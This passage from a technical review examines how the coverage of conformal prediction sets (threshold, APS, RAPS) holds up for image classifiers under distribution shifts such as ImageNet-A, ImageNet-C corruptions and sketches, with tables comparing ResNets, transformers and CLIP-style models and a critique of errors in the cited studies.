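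Threshold coverage for the three main models lies between 0.29 and 0.45. CLIP's first guess is right on 50 percent of the images, so some of its threshold sets must be empty even though the top label is correct. The 200-label calibration makes this likely because, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90 percent of normal photographs of these classes right. When accuracy is that high, threshold sets leave out some correct top labels, as they did on CIFAR-10. All six of Kasa and Taylor's classifiers have threshold coverage above their accuracy, as one would expect if their cutoffs came from 1,000 labels, so the two studies' threshold figures are not comparable.

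These results conflict with Fillioux and colleagues' conclusion that APS does not violate the coverage guarantee under realistic shifts. Their test sets included ImageNet-A. Sharma and Dutta suggest that results differ for models other than CLIP and MetaCLIP. That can't fully explain the conflict, because CLIP and MetaCLIP also fall seven to eight points short of the coverage target in Sharma and Dutta's own tests.

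### What does coverage mean when every image is an error?

Selecting images that a classifier got wrong lowers coverage even when the photographs themselves haven't changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues broke down coverage by the rank of the true label for a ResNet-152 on ordinary validation images. Overall coverage was at the 0.90 target, but on only the images whose true label was not ranked first, it would be about 0.52 for the threshold method and about 0.71 for APS.

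ResNet-152's coverage is far lower on ImageNet-A, 0.176 with the threshold score and 0.402 with APS, even though it classifies 6 percent of the images correctly. By this rough comparison, selecting errors accounts for about half of the loss of coverage with the threshold score and somewhat less than half with APS. The rest comes from images that are harder than ordinary errors. The 15 percent rule removed images that the network nearly classified correctly, and the choice of classes removed many look-alikes, where the true label is often a close second.

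The 15 percent rule also biases the comparison between score functions, because it limits the true label's softmax probability, which is what the threshold score measures. Some of the threshold score's large deficit on ImageNet-A may therefore come from the filter, at least for networks similar to those used for the filtering.

Low coverage on ImageNet-A also doesn't imply low coverage on the photographs it came from. About 11 percent of the dragonfly photographs passed the ResNet-50 filter. Suppose APS sets contained the true label for 20 percent of those and, to pick a number for illustration, 97 percent of the rest. Coverage over all the downloaded dragonflies would be about 0.89, almost on target. A figure from ImageNet-A therefore can't serve as an estimate of coverage in use. It describes how the sets perform on a classifier's worst cases, and estimating coverage in use would also require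 knowing how common those cases are.

### Does selection against one network carry over to others?

A newly trained ResNet-50 reached only 2.17 percent accuracy. It should have scored about 90 percent if the errors had been specific to two particular networks, so nearly all of the difficulty is common to networks of this type. A DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, also scored around 2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80 percent of ImageNet-A, and it still classified less than 2 percent of the remaining images correctly.

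Networks trained on the same photographs seem to learn the same misleading cues. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and that they rely heavily on colour and texture. A strong cue for the wrong class can make a classifier so confident in that class that the APS prediction set leaves out the correct one.

The effect weakens with more data and different architectures. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.4 percent. Two early DeiT models reached 19.0 and 28.2 percent, and the later versions that Kasa and Taylor cite reached 26 and 39 percent.

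ImageNet-A is a biased test for comparing architectures because its images were selected using ResNet-50's errors. ViT-B's APS coverage is 13 points above ResNet-50's on ImageNet-R but 60 points above it on ImageNet-A. ViT-B also leads ResNet-152 by 40 points on ImageNet-A. ResNet-152 wasn't used to select the images, but it shares many of ResNet-50's errors. Part of ViT-B's lead is probably real, since it also leads on ImageNet-R. A natural check would be to compare the models on images selected because ViT-B got them wrong, which might well reverse the order.

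## How does coverage fall as image corruption grows more severe?

Coverage falls slowly while the corruption is mild and steeply once it is strong. With a ResNet-50 and the threshold score, Correia and Louizos measured an average coverage of 0.787 at the lowest severity of ImageNet-C, 0.587 at the middle one and 0.298 at the highest. The type of corruption matters as much as its strength. At the highest severity, Kasa and Taylor found that threshold sets from a ResNet-50 contained the true label for 76 percent of brightened images but only 7 percent of images with reduced contrast.

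### What the programs do to a photograph

The four corruptions that Kasa and Taylor tested, one from each category of ImageNet-C, alter the validation photographs as follows:

- Gaussian noise (noise) adds a separate random amount to each pixel.
- Motion blur (blur) smears the pixels along one direction, as if the camera had moved.
- Brightness (weather) makes the whole image lighter.
- Contrast (digital) pulls every pixel toward the average of the image.

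The severity number, from 1 to 5, only ranks the strength of a corruption. Severity 3 of one type may be harder than severity 3 of another, and the steps between levels of the same type may be unequal.

Damage from contrast loss can stay small at first and then grow quickly as severity rises. Suppose a program reduces each pixel's distance from the average to a tenth of its original value. A bird 60 grey levels darker than the sky would still be visible at 6 levels darker, but feather texture that varied by 4 levels would mostly vanish when the file format rounds to whole levels.

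### Threshold coverage at each severity

Kasa and Taylor report coverage at each severity separately. Their threshold results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-B are:

| Corruption | Classifier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | ResNet-50 | 0.808 | 0.753 | 0.627 | 0.300 | 0.073 |
| Contrast | DeiT-B | 0.853 | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.750 | 0.551 |
| Gaussian noise | ResNet-50 | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.524 | 0.314 | 0.115 |
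| Gaussian noise | DeiT-B | 0.857 | 0.836 | 0.793 | 0.722 | 0.578 |
| Motion blur | ResNet-50 | 0.809 | 0.714 | 0.533 | 0.339 | 0.245 |
| Motion blur | DeiT-B | 0.851 | 0.814 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.513 |
| Brightness | ResNet-50 | 0.871 | 0.860 | 0.840 | 0.809 | 0.756 |
| Brightness | DeiT-B | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.854 | 0.834 |

Even at severity 1, the mildest level, threshold coverage falls below the target for all six classifiers and all four corruptions, with values between 0.78 and 0.88.

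Averaging over the five severities hides most of the change in coverage. ResNet-50's coverage under contrast loss averages 0.512, but it is not close to that value at any severity, and it drops by 33 percentage points between severities 3 and 4. Its average under motion blur is almost the same, at 0.528, but at severity 5 its coverage is more than three times as high under motion blur as under contrast loss.

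The ranking of the corruptions also depends on the classifier. Kasa and Taylor say that motion blur tends to do the most damage on average, but threshold coverage averaged over the six classifiers is practically equal for contrast (0.651), motion blur (0.652) and Gaussian noise (0.658). At severity 5, contrast loss is the worst of the four corruptions for both ResNets and both ViTs, while motion blur is the worst for both DeiTs.

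### All fifteen corruptions

Four corruptions are a small sample of the benchmark. Correia and Louizos (2025) ran all fifteen at severities 1, 3 and 5, with a ResNet-50 and the threshold score. They also computed a cutoff from labelled corrupted images, which brings coverage back to about 0.90:

| Severity | Coverage, clean cutoff | Set size, clean cutoff | Set size, cutoff from corrupted images |
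|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.787 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 0.587 | 3.3 | 80.1 |
| 5 | 0.298 | 3.3 | 338.6 |

Between severities 3 and 5, the coverage of threshold sets falls by half while their average size does not change, so set size again does not indicate the drop in coverage.

The last column shows the average set size when the cutoff is corrected to give 90 percent coverage. At severity 5, a threshold set needs 339 labels on average. Recalibration can therefore restore coverage under strong corruption, but the sets are too large to be useful because the network no longer ranks the labels well enough. On ImageNet-V2, sets remained small after recalibration.

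Several methods use unlabelled corrupted images to correct the cutoff, but they too produce very large sets when corruption is severe. Correia and Louizos reweight the calibration images so that their scores resemble the scores expected on corrupted images. At severity 5, the better of their two variants reaches a coverage of 0.840 with 266 labels per set. A method by Kasa and colleagues, which loosens the cutoff when the classifier's outputs are spread over many labels, reaches 0.861 with 282. At severity 1, both methods exceed the target coverage, reaching 0.948 and 0.966 with sets of 29 and 42 labels, when about 11 labels would have been enough.

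Coverage for the fifteen corruptions varies widely around the averages, with a reported standard deviation of 6 points at severity 1 and 19 points at severity 5. Most of this variation must come from differences between corruptions, since the choice of calibration images alone would contribute under 2 points at a coverage near 0.90.

Kasa and Taylor's four corruptions are representative of the full set of fifteen for ResNet-50. Their average threshold coverage is 0.817, 0.631 and 0.297 at severities 1, 3 and 5, which is 3 to 4 points above the fifteen-corruption average at the first two levels and equal to it at the last. Much of this agreement is due to brightness, since the other three corruptions average 0.144 at severity 5. The full set must therefore include other mild corruptions that raise its average.

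Coverage also falls short at targets other than 0.90. Correia and Louizos averaged the gap between target and actual coverage over all targets from 0 to 1 and found 0.141, 0.267 and 0.388 at the three severities. This average would be 0.5 if coverage were zero at every target. Randomly changing the class frequencies as well as corrupting the images left average coverage at the 0.90 target almost the same, at 0.792, 0.592 and 0.298.

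### RAPS on the four transformers

RAPS loses less coverage than the threshold score, and the difference grows as corruption becomes more severe. The table includes only the transformers because most of the RAPS figures for ResNets are doubtful.

| Corruption | Classifier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | DeiT-S | 0.887 | 0.880 | 0.870 | 0.835 | 0.735 |
| Contrast | DeiT-B | 0.930 | 0.927 | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.797 |
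| Contrast | ViT-S | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.697 | 0.349 |
| Contrast | ViT-B | 0.880 | 0.874 | 0.862 | 0.804 | 0.551 |
| Gaussian noise | DeiT-S | 0.885 | 0.872 | 0.838 | 0.777 | 0.648 |
| Gaussian noise | DeiT-B | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.828 | 0.738 |
| Gaussian noise | ViT-S | 0.867 | 0.849 | 0.802 | 0.714 | 0.535 |
| Gaussian noise | ViT-B | 0.885 | 0.878 | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.696 |
| Motion blur | DeiT-S | 0.882 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.559 |
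| Motion blur | DeiT-B | 0.873 | 0.851 | 0.801 | 0.709 | 0.630 |
| Motion blur | ViT-S | 0.868 | 0.843 | 0.785 | 0.688 | 0.610 |
| Motion blur | ViT-B | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.684 |
| Brightness | DeiT-S | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.865 |
| Brightness | DeiT-B | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| Brightness | ViT-S | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| Brightness | ViT-B | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.874 | 0.862 |

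RAPS coverage is about one percentage point higher than that of the threshold score on slightly brightened images. The gap is 12 to 14 points under the strongest motion blur, and 27 points for ViT-B under the strongest contrast loss. The sets remain small, averaging between 1.8 and 4.4 labels across the four corruptions.

Kasa and Taylor conclude that RAPS with DeiT-B or ViT-B stays within a few percent of the target coverage up to severity 3 on most corruptions. Their results support this for brightness, contrast and noise, but under motion blur, coverage with both classifiers is already 8 to 10 points below the target at severity 3.

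Some of these curves still drop steeply at the end. Under contrast loss, ViT-S's coverage falls 4 points between severities 1 and 3, then another 48 by severity 5. Neither drop is apparent from the model's average of 0.719.

### APS and the cost of covering too much

For APS, Kasa and Taylor report only averages over the five severities. Each cell gives coverage, followed by the average number of labels per set:

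| Classifier | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.878 (178) | 0.815 (115) | 0.864 (118) | 0.902 (28) |
| ResNet-152 | 0.844 (138) | 0.839 (85) | 0.873 (81) | 0.904 (21) |
| DeiT-S | 0.927 (144) | 0.940 (236) | 0.933 (253) | 0.917 (132) |
| DeiT-B | 0.984 (216) | 0.945 (84) | 0.897 (43) | 0.915 (23) |
| ViT-S | 0.899 (90) | 0.887 (41) | 0.884 (31) | 0.895 (8) |
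| ViT-B | 0.913 (83) | 0.912 (34) | 0.894 (27) | 0.899 (8) |

Eleven of the 24 averages are above the target, but except on brightened images, the sets contain at least 27 labels, and usually many more.

DeiT-B under contrast loss is the most extreme case. Its APS sets have an average coverage of 0.984 across the five severities. Coverage cannot exceed 1, so it must be at least about 0.92 at every severity, which is above the target. These sets contain 216 labels on average, while RAPS covers 0.892 of the same images with an average of 4.4 labels. APS adds more than 200 labels per image to gain 9 points of coverage, so its sets are of little use to anyone who has to choose among the labels.

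APS covers too much when the classifier's confidence falls further than its accuracy, because the flatter probabilities enlarge its sets more than the classifier's errors justify. Suppose a classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.20 and spreads the other 0.80 evenly over the remaining 999 labels. With a score cutoff of 0.92, the set contains 900 labels. If the top label is right 73 percent of the time, about DeiT-B's average accuracy under contrast loss, and the true label is otherwise equally likely to be any of the rest, coverage is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.90, or 0.97. The top label's stated probability is far too low, and this error raises coverage.

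APS coverage can also be poor at the highest severity even when its average across severities is near the target. ResNet-50's average under contrast loss is 0.878, about two points below the target. Coverage of 0.95 at each of the first four severities and 0.59 at the fifth would give that average. Only measurements at each severity can show whether coverage follows a pattern like this.

### APS severity curves for zero-shot models

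Sharma and Dutta (2026) supply such measurements for CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. They used 5,000 images and three corruptions: Gaussian noise, motion blur and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller. Averaged over the three corruptions, APS coverage was:

| Model | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.905 | 0.866 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.884 | 0.756 |
| SigLIP | 0.885 | 0.700 |

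With 5,000 test images, chance alone would move coverage by about half a percentage point, so CLIP is on target at severity 1 and the other two models are slightly below target. The three models rank in the same order by coverage on each corruption.

Noise lowers coverage the most and JPEG compression the least. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the models' APS sets average between 146 and 271 labels, yet SigLIP's coverage is only 0.53. So large sets can still have low coverage, unlike with DeiT-B. Random sets of 271 labels would contain the true label 27 percent of the time, so much of SigLIP's remaining coverage may come from set size alone. The threshold method's coverage falls to between 0.15 and 0.32.

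A smaller experiment in the same work shows all five steps for APS. Sharma and Dutta calibrated CLIP on clean photographs from Stanford Cars, a collection of 196 car models, and tested it on blurred copies:

| Blur severity | Accuracy | APS coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0.902 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.908 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.912 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.906 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 42% | 0.897 | 13.2 |
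| 5 | 31% | 0.857 | 24.8 |

Up to severity 4, the prediction sets grow enough to offset the lost accuracy, so coverage hardly changes. At severity 5, the sets almost double in size again, but coverage still drops. These results come from one model on a small set of classes, and the pattern does not hold for every model. On blurred photographs of food in 101 classes, the same procedure gave coverage of 0.931 with CLIP, 0.881 with SigLIP and 0.807 with OpenCLIP.

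### Errors in the severity table

The mislabelled "Gaussian blur" column in Kasa and Taylor's severity table, mentioned in the discussion of ImageNet-V2, matches the Gaussian noise averages for all six classifiers. With the threshold score, the two sets of averages differ by at most 0.005. That is too much for rounding, and the contrast figures agree to within 0.001, so the two sets of noise figures probably come from separate runs.

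The same check reveals two smaller problems. Under motion blur at severity 1, ResNet-152 and DeiT-S have identical entries, 0.852 for the threshold score and 0.882 for RAPS. ResNet-152's reported averages imply values of about 0.836 and 0.815, so someone probably copied the DeiT-S values into the wrong row.

For ViT-S on brightened images, the five threshold values average 0.850, but the reported average is 0.869, which is the average of the five RAPS values. Copying from the wrong column would explain this, and it makes the APS figure in that row slightly suspect too. None of these errors changes the shape of the curves.

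### Corrupted copies of the calibration images

The overlap between calibration and test photographs appears to affect Kasa and Taylor's results, since they list all 50,000 images for ImageNet-C. If so, the calibration and test scores are not independent, because a photograph that is hard to classify when clean usually stays hard after corruption.

The overlap between calibration and test images would have its largest effect at zero corruption strength. The test set would then consist of the 25,000 calibration images and 25,000 others. Coverage on the calibration images would be 0.90, because the cutoff is the score that 90 percent of them do not exceed. Only coverage on the other half could deviate by chance. The standard deviation of the overall coverage would be 0.0013, compared with 0.0023 for 50,000 independent test images.

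The overlap therefore makes measured coverage vary less than the usual formula implies, but does not noticeably raise or lower it. This effect presumably weakens as the corruption grows stronger, because the copies resemble their originals less. It is far too small to cause or hide the losses in the tables above.

Correia and Louizos avoid the problem by keeping every photograph used for calibration out of the corrupted test set. They calibrate on only 300 images and test on 30,000. With so few calibration images, coverage would vary by about 1.7 percentage points between runs even without a shift, so they repeat each experiment ten times. The small calibration set adds more noise than an overlap between the calibration and test sets would remove.

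An average over five severities uses the same 50,000 photographs five times, rather than 250,000 independent images.

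## Which classifiers keep the most coverage?

The classifiers whose accuracy falls least under a shift usually keep the most coverage. With APS, however, two equally accurate classifiers can differ in coverage by more than ten points. The identity used earlier for the sketches splits coverage into accuracy times coverage on correctly classified images, plus error rate times coverage on misclassified ones. With the rates from Sharma and Dutta, CLIP's APS coverage on ImageNet-Sketch is 0.48 × 0.98 + 0.52 × 0.75, or about 0.86.

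### When does higher accuracy bring higher coverage?

Each additional image a classifier gets right raises expected coverage by the difference between its coverage rates on correctly classified and misclassified images. For CLIP on sketches the difference is 0.23, so ten more points of accuracy would add 2.3 points of coverage if neither rate changed. Coverage depends more on accuracy with the threshold score than with APS. Angelopoulos and colleagues' measurements of a ResNet-152 on ordinary images imply rates of 1.00 and 0.52 for the threshold score, and 0.95 and 0.71 for APS. At those rates, losing ten points of accuracy would lower coverage by 4.8 points with the threshold score and 2.4 points with APS.

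Real losses are larger because a shift also lowers the rates. In tests by Kasa and Taylor, ResNet-152 lost 11 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2. With fixed rates, threshold coverage would have fallen by about 5 points, but it fell by 8.5. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell by 37 points. With fixed rates, coverage would have fallen by 18 points, but it also fell by 37. The extra errors therefore account for about half of the coverage loss on ImageNet-R. The rest occurred because the classifier is less confident when it is right and ranks the true label lower when it is wrong.

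Higher accuracy sometimes brings little extra coverage, because calibration gives a more accurate classifier a stricter cutoff. On ImageNet-R, ViT-B is 21 points more accurate than ResNet-50, but its threshold coverage is only 8 points higher. ResNet-50's coverage is 14 points above its accuracy, while ViT-B's is one point above.

Kasa and Taylor's plots show the same difference between score functions. RAPS coverage rises almost linearly with accuracy, and threshold coverage gains less.

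### ResNet, DeiT and ViT

Averages over Kasa and Taylor's four corruptions and all five severities summarise how their six classifiers compare:

| Classifier | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrupted | Threshold coverage | APS coverage | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 42.5% | 0.59 | 0.865 | 110 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 48.9% | 0.64 | 0.865 | 81 |
| DeiT-S | 81.3% | 65.5% | 0.76 | 0.929 | 191 |
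| DeiT-B | 83.8% | 70.9% | 0.77 | 0.935 | 92 |
| ViT-S | 81.3% | 62.0% | 0.71 | 0.891 | 43 |
| ViT-B | 84.6% | 69.6% | 0.75 | 0.905 | 38 |

With both scores, the four transformers keep more coverage than the two ResNets. Their accuracy also falls less, by 13 to 19 points compared with 29 to 34 for the ResNets.

The drop in a classifier's accuracy is a good guide to its threshold coverage. For every classifier and test set in the study, threshold coverage fell by 0.6 to 1.25 points for each point of accuracy lost (using the corrected brightness value for ViT-S). Threshold coverage on ImageNet-V2 was nearly the same for all six classifiers because they all lost between 10 and 13 points of accuracy there, and the more accurate ones lost slightly more coverage per point.

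A classifier's accuracy on shifted images predicts its coverage less well than the drop in its accuracy does. ResNet-50 on brightened images and ViT-B on low-contrast images are both 65 percent accurate, but their threshold coverage is 0.83 and 0.68, respectively. The shift reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 11 points and ViT-B's by almost 20.

Larger networks keep more threshold coverage under most of these shifts. On ImageNet-R, moving from the smaller to the larger member of a family adds 3 points for the ResNets, 5 for DeiT and 6.5 for ViT. APS coverage doesn't always increase with network size, because DeiT-S returns much larger sets than DeiT-B.

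Extra training data can't be the main reason transformers keep more coverage. Of the transformers, only the two ViT models had extra data, from ImageNet-21k, and DeiT keeps at least as much coverage under corruption without it. Two remaining explanations are the architecture and the training procedure, which Kasa and Taylor describe as carefully designed for DeiT. They did not test a ResNet trained with DeiT's procedure, which would be needed to separate the two.

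Kasa and Taylor's results on ImageNet-W show the same pattern more clearly. This test set consists of the validation images with a translucent watermark added, because some networks had learned to use watermarks as a shortcut for predicting the label. Both ResNets lost 27 to 30 points of accuracy, while the transformers, including the two DeiT models, lost 5 to 7.

| Classifier | Threshold coverage, ImageNet-W | APS coverage, ImageNet-W | APS set size, ImageNet-W |
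|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.657 | 0.734 | 12.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.637 | 0.741 | 12.2 |
| DeiT-S | 0.851 | 0.904 | 111.1 |
| DeiT-B | 0.855 | 0.909 | 22.4 |
| ViT-S | 0.842 | 0.909 | 9.2 |
| ViT-B | 0.855 | 0.912 | 9.0 |

The larger ResNet had the same accuracy here as ResNet-50, just under 49 percent, so its extra layers did not reduce the dependence on watermarks. The RAPS results don't help compare architectures, since Kasa and Taylor used different penalties for ResNets and transformers.

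### Why do some transformers return very large APS sets?

As with DeiT-S, a long tail of small probabilities on unlikely labels hardly affects threshold sets but can make APS sets enormous.

Fillioux and colleagues compared a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels with pretrained models of similar accuracy. All of them reached 0.900 coverage on the original images:

| Model | Accuracy | Threshold set size | APS set size | RAPS set size |
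|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 76.1% | 2.36 | 38.75 | 4.46 |
| MetaCLIP | 75.8% | 2.39 | 9.43 | 2.84 |
| CLIP | 72.0% | 3.03 | 9.50 | 3.73 |

MetaCLIP is the closest match to the supervised network. Their threshold sets are practically the same size, so the two are about equally good at separating the few most plausible labels from the rest, but their APS sets differ in size by a factor of four. When Fillioux and colleagues compared the supervised network with CLIP, they found that the difference came from a large group of images rather than a few extreme sets.

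Label smoothing is a plausible cause. This common technique trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain. With a smoothing value of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target probability is 0.9001 for the true label and 0.0001 for each wrong label. Suppose the network outputs these probabilities for an easy photograph, and the score cutoff is 0.95. The threshold method returns one label. APS returns 500, because it needs 499 wrong labels to raise the sum from 0.9001 to 0.95. RAPS, with λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2, returns two.

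In this example, raising the APS cutoff from 0.95 to 0.96 would add 100 labels to the set. When the tail is long, small changes in the cutoff or the top probability therefore have a large effect on set size. Training on blends of two images could have a similar effect. Neither Fillioux and colleagues nor Kasa and Taylor test these explanations.

Supervised training does not always produce long tails. Kasa and Taylor's ViT-S and ViT-B were also trained on labels, yet their APS sets on the original images are about a twentieth the size of DeiT-S's. The difference must come from something more specific than supervision, such as the loss function, the image blending or the pretraining data.

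A classifier whose predicted probabilities have a long tail can look robust under a shift. DeiT-S and ViT-S are useful to compare because they have nearly the same accuracy on the original images and on all three natural shifts that Kasa and Taylor tested. With the threshold score, their coverage on these shifts differs by at most about two points. With APS, DeiT-S's coverage is higher by 3 points on ImageNet-V2, 7 on ImageNet-R and 16 on ImageNet-A, but its sets are between three and sixteen times as large as ViT-S's. The larger sets raise coverage on misclassified images, which makes DeiT-S look much safer than ViT-S even though it is no better at recognising the objects.

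A model can also spread probability among the labels near the top of its list, as CLIP does. Sharma and Dutta measured the entropy of the models' predictions, which is higher when probability is more evenly spread. On the original images, CLIP averaged 1.27 nats, compared with 0.69 for OpenCLIP and 0.73 for SigLIP. CLIP's average corresponds to an even split among about 3.6 labels, and the other averages correspond to an even split between about two.

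CLIP's lower accuracy does not explain its larger sets. When Sharma and Dutta looked only at images that each model classified correctly, CLIP's APS sets still averaged 7.25 labels, compared with 3.18 for OpenCLIP and 2.86 for SigLIP.

### Seventeen foundation models

Fillioux and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) tested 17 large pretrained models. Six are DINO and DINOv2 vision transformers and three are VICReg convolutional networks, all trained on images without labels. The other eight combine vision and language: five CLIP models, MetaCLIP, LLaVA and Phi 3.5. Most of the 17 models cannot output ImageNet classes by themselves, so the researchers froze each one and trained a single linear layer on top of it, which is called linear probing.

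On the original images, more accurate models generally produced smaller threshold sets. The average size fell from 4.24 labels for the smallest VICReg model, at 72 percent accuracy, to 1.18 for the largest DINOv2 model, at 87 percent. (The appendix labels the accuracy figures F1 scores, but the main text gives the same numbers as accuracy.) The size of APS sets was less closely related to accuracy. Two CLIP models were about 84 percent accurate, but their APS sets averaged 4.40 labels for the smaller model and 7.85 for the larger.

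For the shifted test sets, the appendix gives results for three of the 17 models:

| Test set | Model | Threshold coverage | APS coverage | RAPS coverage | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | DINOv2-B | 0.879 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 9.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | VICReg | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | CLIP | 0.877 | 0.864 | 0.882 | 6.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | DINOv2-B | 0.884 | 0.904 | 0.893 | 10.9 |
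| ImageNet-Sketch | VICReg | 0.826 | 0.879 | 0.830 | 22.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | CLIP | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.878 | 13.0 |
| ImageNet-R | DINOv2-B | 0.867 | 0.910 | 0.879 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-R | VICReg | 0.761 | 0.897 | 0.742 | 27.4 |
| ImageNet-R | CLIP | 0.893 | 0.930 | 0.890 | 11.9 |
| ImageNet-A | DINOv2-B | 0.646 | 0.897 | 0.734 | 25.3 |
| ImageNet-A | VICReg | 0.531 | 0.879 | 0.511 | 59.8 |
| ImageNet-A | CLIP | 0.648 | 0.912 | 0.624 | 39.4 |

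VICReg has the lowest coverage in most rows and the largest APS sets in all of them. Fillioux and colleagues conclude that shift affects transformer models less than convolutional ones. The evidence is weak, because VICReg is the only convolutional network of the three compared and was trained differently from the other two. Their 17 models include two CLIP models with convolutional image encoders. Comparing those with the CLIP transformers on shifted images would be a fairer test.

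### Does APS really hold its coverage?

The claim in the study's abstract that APS does not violate the coverage guarantee is too strong even for the study's own data. Five of the twelve APS values in the table fall short of the target by more than chance would easily explain, including all three on ImageNet-V2, where CLIP is 3.6 points below. The main text uses the more careful wording "satisfied (or nearly satisfied)".

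Fillioux and colleagues report much better figures than other studies. On sketches, they report coverage of 0.900 with an average of 13.0 labels per set, while Sharma and Dutta measured 0.861 with 26.7 labels for zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet-A, coverage was 0.912 in Fillioux and colleagues' study and 0.817 in Sharma and Dutta's.

Part of the difference could come from the classifier. A linear layer trained on labelled images and a zero-shot classifier that matches images to text give different probabilities, even when both use the same frozen CLIP model. Larger sets also account for some of the difference on ImageNet-A. CLIP's sets have 39 labels in the linear-probe study, whereas Sharma and Dutta's three zero-shot models average about 8. This comparison depends on the number of possible labels, because 39 random labels would cover about 20 percent of the images if there were 200 possible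 labels and 4 percent if there were 1,000.

A more serious possibility is that the linear layers were trained on shifted images. Fillioux and colleagues write that they adapted each model to ImageNet and calibrated it there, then tested it on "the ImageNet version used for adaptation", and repeated this for each variant. This could mean that they trained every layer on ordinary ImageNet photographs, or that they trained a separate layer for each variant, partly on the kind of image later used to test it.

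VICReg's results are hard to reconcile with the first reading. It is about as accurate as a ResNet-50 on the original images, but its threshold sets cover 83 percent of the sketches, compared with 38 percent for the ResNet-50 in Yilmaz and Heckel's study. On ImageNet-R, the figures are 76 percent for VICReg and 50 percent for ResNet-50.

The set sizes on ImageNet-V2 are also odd. CLIP's APS sets shrink from 9.5 labels on the original images to 6.8, and VICReg's shrink slightly too. But APS sets grew on ImageNet-V2 for all nine classifiers tested with a fixed cutoff by Kasa and Taylor and by Sharma and Dutta. If each test set had its own linear layer, it would also have its own cutoff, and the sizes would not be comparable.

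The second reading doesn't explain everything, though. ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, so a layer trained on part of it should make less confident predictions than one trained on ImageNet, and need larger sets. Only the code or a rerun could show which reading is right. Until then, these results are weak evidence that APS keeps its coverage when the classifier wasn't trained on the new kind of image.

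A separate experiment in the study tested four methods of adapting CLIP with 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class. APS sets shrank from 10.1 labels to between 6.3 and 7.2 on the original images, but barely changed on sketches, going from 37.2 labels to between 34.4 and 37.3. The cutoffs were probably set using the sketches themselves, because zero-shot CLIP needs a little under 40 labels to cover 90 percent of them. If so, the adaptation helped CLIP narrow down the labels of photographs but hardly helped with sketches.

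### Larger models gain accuracy but not coverage on sketches

Sharma and Dutta tested three sizes each of CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP in 2026. The last column of the table uses the identity to estimate coverage on misclassified sketches, assuming that APS sets contain the true label for 98 percent of the correctly classified ones at every size:

| Model | Sketch accuracy, smallest → middle → largest | APS coverage, smallest → middle → largest | Estimated coverage on errors, smallest → largest |
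|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48% → 60% → 61% | 0.86 → 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.75 → 0.65 |
| OpenCLIP | 56% → 63% → 67% | 0.86 → 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.62 |
| SigLIP | 66% → 71% → 73% | 0.87 → 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.64 → 0.54 |

The larger models are 7 to 13 points more accurate but have no extra coverage. The estimates suggest that a larger model misclassifies fewer sketches, but its sets include the correct label for a smaller share of those it does misclassify, and the two effects cancel out. The sketches it still gets wrong are probably harder, and its sets are also smaller. CLIP's sets shrink from 26.7 labels to 15.2.

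On sketches, larger models therefore give about the same coverage with prediction sets little more than half as large. Coverage on ImageNet-R also changed little with model size, staying between 0.88 and 0.91. Larger models gained coverage only on ImageNet-A. These results come from one model at each size, all of them transformers, so they may not apply to convolutional networks.

Changing the training data while keeping the model size fixed had a similarly small effect. MetaCLIP, DataComp and DFN all classify 60 to 61 percent of the sketches correctly. Their APS coverage is 0.862, 0.854 and 0.843, with 16.3, 10.1 and 7.4 labels per set. As with DeiT-S and ViT-S, the model with larger sets keeps slightly more coverage at nearly equal accuracy. DFN has the lowest coverage of the three, even though it is the most accurate on the original photographs.

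### Have web-trained models already seen these shifts?

Sketches and blurred photographs may be barely a shift for a model trained on billions of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to such models, and they offer three kinds of evidence.

The researchers who built the LAION-C test set first searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images with captions, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, weather and digital effects like those in ImageNet-C. They therefore gave LAION-C six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Models did much worse on it than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 broad classes. The researchers also computed the Fréchet distance between image collections, which compares the average and spread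 of the features that a neural network extracts. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

The example images show convincingly that web data contain such corruptions, but not how often. The accuracy comparison is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues tuned the strongest distortions until either people or a vision transformer could only guess, so low accuracy on LAION-C is partly a result of that tuning. A familiar distortion can also lower accuracy if it destroys enough of the picture.

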